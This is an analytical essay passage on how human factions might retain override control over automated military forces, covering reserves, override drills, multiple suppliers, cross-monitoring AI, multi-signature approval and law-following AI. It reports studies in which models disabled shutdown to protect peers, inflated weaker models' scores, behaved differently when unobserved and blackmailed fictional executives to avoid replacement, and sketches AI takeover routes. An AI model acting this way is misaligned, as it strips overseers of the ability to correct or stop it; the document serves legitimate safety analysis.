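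Usable strength is also much smaller than headcount. For a reserve with a strength of 100 on paper, *H* is 40 if half its members would report for duty and four-fifths of those could still do the job. The share who report depends partly on what each expects the others to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to convince every soldier that the coup has already won. If the reservists all think the machines are unbeatable, *H* may be close to zero however well they have trained.

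The people must also finish before the machines can respond. Suppose a crew needs an hour to drive to a power station and ten minutes to shut it down, and the machines can get robots there in 40 minutes. If the machines detect the crew setting off, the robots arrive first, even though *H* is above the threshold. If the crew already works at the station, it needs only ten minutes and should succeed.

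The time a faction has to act starts when the machines could first notice the plan to override them. If a leader sends the order over a network that the machines read, it warns them before the crew has left home. If an AI assistant takes the minutes while the leader discusses the plan, they are warned even earlier. The machines might also move first, by putting robots at the power station the night before they stop obeying. The faction would then have no time at all, so its chances are much better if it acts first.

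### How control can disappear while every order is obeyed

A faction can fall below the threshold without any disobedience. Suppose it starts comfortably above the threshold, with *H* at 40, *A* at 100 and *f* at 0.3. It recruits nobody, loses 12 per cent of its people a year, and increases its number of machines by 20 per cent a year. It falls below the threshold after about 11 months, while the robots still patrol as usual and carry out the leader's orders.

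A change in *f* can be even harder to notice because it can look like a routine staffing decision. A manager might give the night shift at a power station to robots because human guards keep falling asleep. The next morning, the faction has the same number of soldiers and machines, but its people can no longer shut down the station without a fight.

An invented scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* shows why nobody might raise the alarm. A council controls American AI development, and AI systems from one company draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information reaches its members. By 2035 hardly anyone can get an unbiased picture of what is happening. The company's executives could seize the council but don't need to, because they already get the decisions they want through small changes to risk assessments. The beneficiaries in this scenario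 are human, but a misaligned AI in the same position could get its way by the same means while the council kept voting.

A leader who never orders anything that the enforcers would resist will therefore see no difference between the two sides of the threshold.

### Why testing control may be dangerous

Leaders could avoid uncertainty about whether they can still override their automated forces by testing their control regularly. One danger of a thorough test is that a rival or a foreign army may attack while the machines are off, when the faction has only its human reserve to defend it.

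A drill in removing the automated forces is fairly safe if the systems know about it, but the leader learns little from it because a disobedient system can cooperate and wait. If he doesn't announce the drill, the systems may be unable to distinguish it from a real attempt to remove them, and any system that would ever resist removal has good reason to resist then. The leader could start the revolt he was trying to prepare for, possibly when much of his reserve is unavailable.

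Even a successful override drill shows the machines which roads the crews use and how long they take. A failed drill is worse because everyone who took part learns that the leader cannot stop his own army. Officials who obeyed him because they thought he could crush them might reconsider.

The faction could reduce the danger by testing one part of the force at a time. If it has 24 power stations and shuts down one each month, chosen by drawing lots, it will test them all in two years while most of the force stays on duty. These tests would reveal rusted switches and crews who have forgotten the procedure, but not what happens when someone tries to shut down all 24 at once. A system planning a revolt could accept losing one station for an afternoon.

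### Several independent suppliers

Human forces are expensive and may stage a coup, so a faction might look for a way to control its machines that needs fewer people. The most obvious way is to buy the machines from several suppliers so that one bad system cannot take control of everything, much as rulers counterbalance one regiment with another.

Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the automated force, and *f* is 1. If one supplier's machines disobey, people need a strength of about 33 to stop them, so an *H* of 40 is enough even if the other machines do nothing. If two suppliers' machines disobey, people need about 67, so 40 is not enough on its own, although the loyal third could add 33 for a total of 73. If all three disobey, the faction is no better off than if it had relied on a single supplier.

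The benefit therefore depends on how often the systems would fail together. Suppose each of three systems has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, all three are misaligned one time in a thousand. But if half of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as a training method that every company uses, the chance that all three are misaligned rises to about 5 per cent, fifty times as high.

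Studies of their mistakes suggest that AI systems are quite similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed, though nobody had announced any connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that pattern has continued, the much stronger models of 2026 may be even more alike.

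Switching vendors may matter less than switching models. In the tests in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model failed together on 90 per cent of the missions where either failed. Using a different model weakened the link between failures every time, but choosing one from another vendor made no significant further difference. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also finds that systems from six laboratories tended to fail on the same items, though it used only 41 items and draws no conclusion about how well a mixed panel would work.

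Mixing models helps somewhat. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about software security, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But on questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together were right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

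These studies all measure errors, such as wrong answers about Colombian law, which are very different from a plan to seize a ministry. Two systems might make the same mistakes and still have different goals. But the results weaken the assumption that systems from different brands will fail at different times. As Davidson and colleagues warn, separate manufacturers may also all rely on one AI project's systems, so a faction would have to trace each supplier back to the models behind it.

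Systems with different flaws might also cooperate. The blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that if badly misaligned AI systems ran the American and Chinese militaries, they might work together against both governments despite having different goals. Systems from different suppliers inside one country would find it easier to cooperate because they would already share radio channels and patrol routes. Each system might prefer a share of the country to the risk of being retrained.

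The loyal systems might not fight either. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that someone might carry out a coup with 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might well choose inaction as the safe default because people don't want robots to take sides in a civil war. A faction that relied on loyal machines to fight disloyal ones would need to have them trained for it, and would then own machines trained to attack the government's own forces.

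### AI systems that watch one another

AI monitors are cheaper than a second army, and unlike human inspectors they can read every log. Davidson and colleagues favour having systems from different projects watch each other in high-stakes settings. The monitors would mainly help the faction notice disobedience, and somebody else would have to stop it.

Ghanem uses a formula from the study of software reliability to show how shared weaknesses undermine such a check. Let *b* be the chance that one system misbehaves in a given situation, and *t* the chance that its monitor would miss it. Then, averaged over all situations,

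chance of unseen misbehaviour = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the first system tends to misbehave in the same situations in which the monitor tends to miss it. Suppose each system fails 10 per cent of the time on average. With no covariance, unseen misbehaviour occurs 1 per cent of the time. If one situation in ten is hard for both systems, and each fails 55 per cent of the time there and 5 per cent of the time elsewhere, the averages are still 10 per cent. But unseen misbehaviour then occurs 3.25 per cent of the time, more than three times as often.

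A monitor that deliberately covered for the other system would raise the figure to 10 per cent. Some evidence suggests this could happen. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models in its experiments, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, acted to protect other models without being asked to, for example by disabling shutdown processes. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores of weaker ones to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Some graded honestly when they thought people were watching but behaved differently when they thought they were unobserved.

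The experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and their set-up, in which a bad grade leads to shutdown, may have encouraged the behaviour. Still, this is the behaviour a faction would most need its monitors to avoid. When *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared in 2025, there was little research on whether AI systems would collude in dangerous situations, partly because developers tested their systems in isolation.

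Ghanem recommends measuring how often each pair of systems fails together, and measuring again whenever a company updates a model. Simple devices can also check some things that AI monitors might miss. For example, a meter on the cable into a data centre can show that the machines are drawing power they should not be using, without relying on an AI's judgment. Ghanem argues that if an attacker has corrupted what all the AI systems share, the only control left is the authority to halt them from outside. A faction would still need people to carry out that shutdown.

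### Limits on one commander, and approval by several people

Some proposals divide control among people rather than among machines. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could then use a large force only by persuading many subordinates. If 20 officers each command a twentieth of the machines, a plotter among them controls 5 per cent of the force and, like plotters in the past, has to recruit the other officers one by one to control the rest.

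Forethought also proposes geofencing, which makes a weapon work only in certain places. Davidson and colleagues consider a stricter rule, that AI weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only the human army could deal with an armed rebellion at home. That rule would also help keep *H* high, because the state would have to keep recruiting people to put down rebellions. A faction that had automated because its soldiers might refuse to shoot at crowds would strongly oppose the rule.

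Another design lets the machines act together but requires several people to approve their orders, with more signatures for bigger operations and perhaps a court that can veto illegal orders. Suppose five officials must sign, and each has a 20 per cent chance of signing an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all five sign about three times in 10,000. If the leader appointed all five and they copy whoever decides first, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with one official.

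Both designs protect against a human who misuses obedient machines but do little about machines that disobey. If the 20 officers' weapons all run the same model and it stops taking orders, the officers can only report it, though 20 people may notice sooner than one. The signature rule, like the officer who approves strikes, can stop the machines only if they first request approval.

Shared approval could also make an override slower. If five officials had to sign before anyone could stop the machines, the robots would probably reach their target before the fifth official signed. It makes more sense to require several people to start an attack and only one to stop it, but that one person could disarm the country in the middle of a war. A state might let any one official stop the force for an hour and require others to approve a longer stop.

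### AI trained to follow the law

The last substitute would be to build the limit into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their employer whenever that seems worth the risk, and argues that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

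The two kinds may be hard to tell apart from the outside. The article compares a good henchman to a drug smuggler whose years of careful driving do not show that he respects the law, since a speeding ticket could expose the cargo.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, raises the similar objection that an AI system might obey the law only while it thinks someone is watching. It describes a study in which eight models received 322 requests to help violate the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 per cent. This is encouraging, but the requests were openly illegal. The critique also cites tests in which models from several companies blackmailed fictional executives to avoid being replaced, even though some had been instructed not to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for evaluators to test whether AI systems uphold legal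 rules, since most tests so far have measured how well they perform legal tasks.

In the study of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Human police officers who misread a statute will often misread it differently, and a colleague may object. AI police might all misread it the same way and make the same kind of unlawful arrest at the same time.

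Someone also has to settle what the law means when it is unclear. Davidson and colleagues consider training AI to follow a committee's rulings, much as officials follow a court's. But if superhuman machines obeyed the committee completely, it could use them to take over the country, whereas a human army would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. Davidson and colleagues suggest training the machines to predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admit this is harder to define.

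For a faction worried about losing control, law-following AI is a substitute for loyalty but doesn't provide a means of override. If the training works, the machines will accept a lawful order to shut down, so nobody has to force them. If it has failed, the faction still faces a disobedient army, and the law won't help it reach the circuit breakers to cut the machines' power.

### Whom the safeguards serve

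Most of these proposals are meant to protect the public from a leader. Davidson and colleagues say their analysis of safeguards applies specifically to democracies. Forethought stresses that making AI obedient is not enough, because "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic". A court that can stop the president's robots protects the public, but to the president it is one more rival.

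A faction that wanted to keep control for itself would adopt the off-switches, the private radio network and the human guards at the power stations, and put its leader in charge of them all. It would probably also buy from several suppliers. It would leave out the judicial veto and the law-following AI, which would mostly get in its way. If it did this well, it would have excellent control of its machines and pass every check in the first table, but its citizens would be living under a tyranny.

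The faction could also remove protections others had put in place, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader cannot easily remove all of them alone, since some are in contracts with companies. They add that many people seize power only when they see an easy chance, so even removable safeguards may prevent some attempts. Their argument seems right for a democracy with working courts, but it is weaker once a faction controls the state and can threaten the companies.

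Protecting the public may also conflict with making AI safe. Planned Obsolescence notes that keeping several AI companies equally strong would stop any one of them from dominating the state, but a close race would leave each with less time to work on alignment. It favors requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside party would have to verify compliance with both rules, and a faction that has just seized power is unlikely to allow this.

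Human forces can serve the dictator or the public, depending on whom they obey. A brigade that could rescue a dictator from his robots might also refuse to fire on a crowd. If he has picked the brigade for personal loyalty, it would probably rescue him but also fire on the crowd if he ordered it to.

Citizens might have reason to want a dictator to keep his override, because he will eventually die, while a misaligned AI that nobody could stop might rule for much longer. But the override also makes him more secure while he lives. A foreign government that helped him install off-switches would reduce the danger from AI but also strengthen his oppressive rule.
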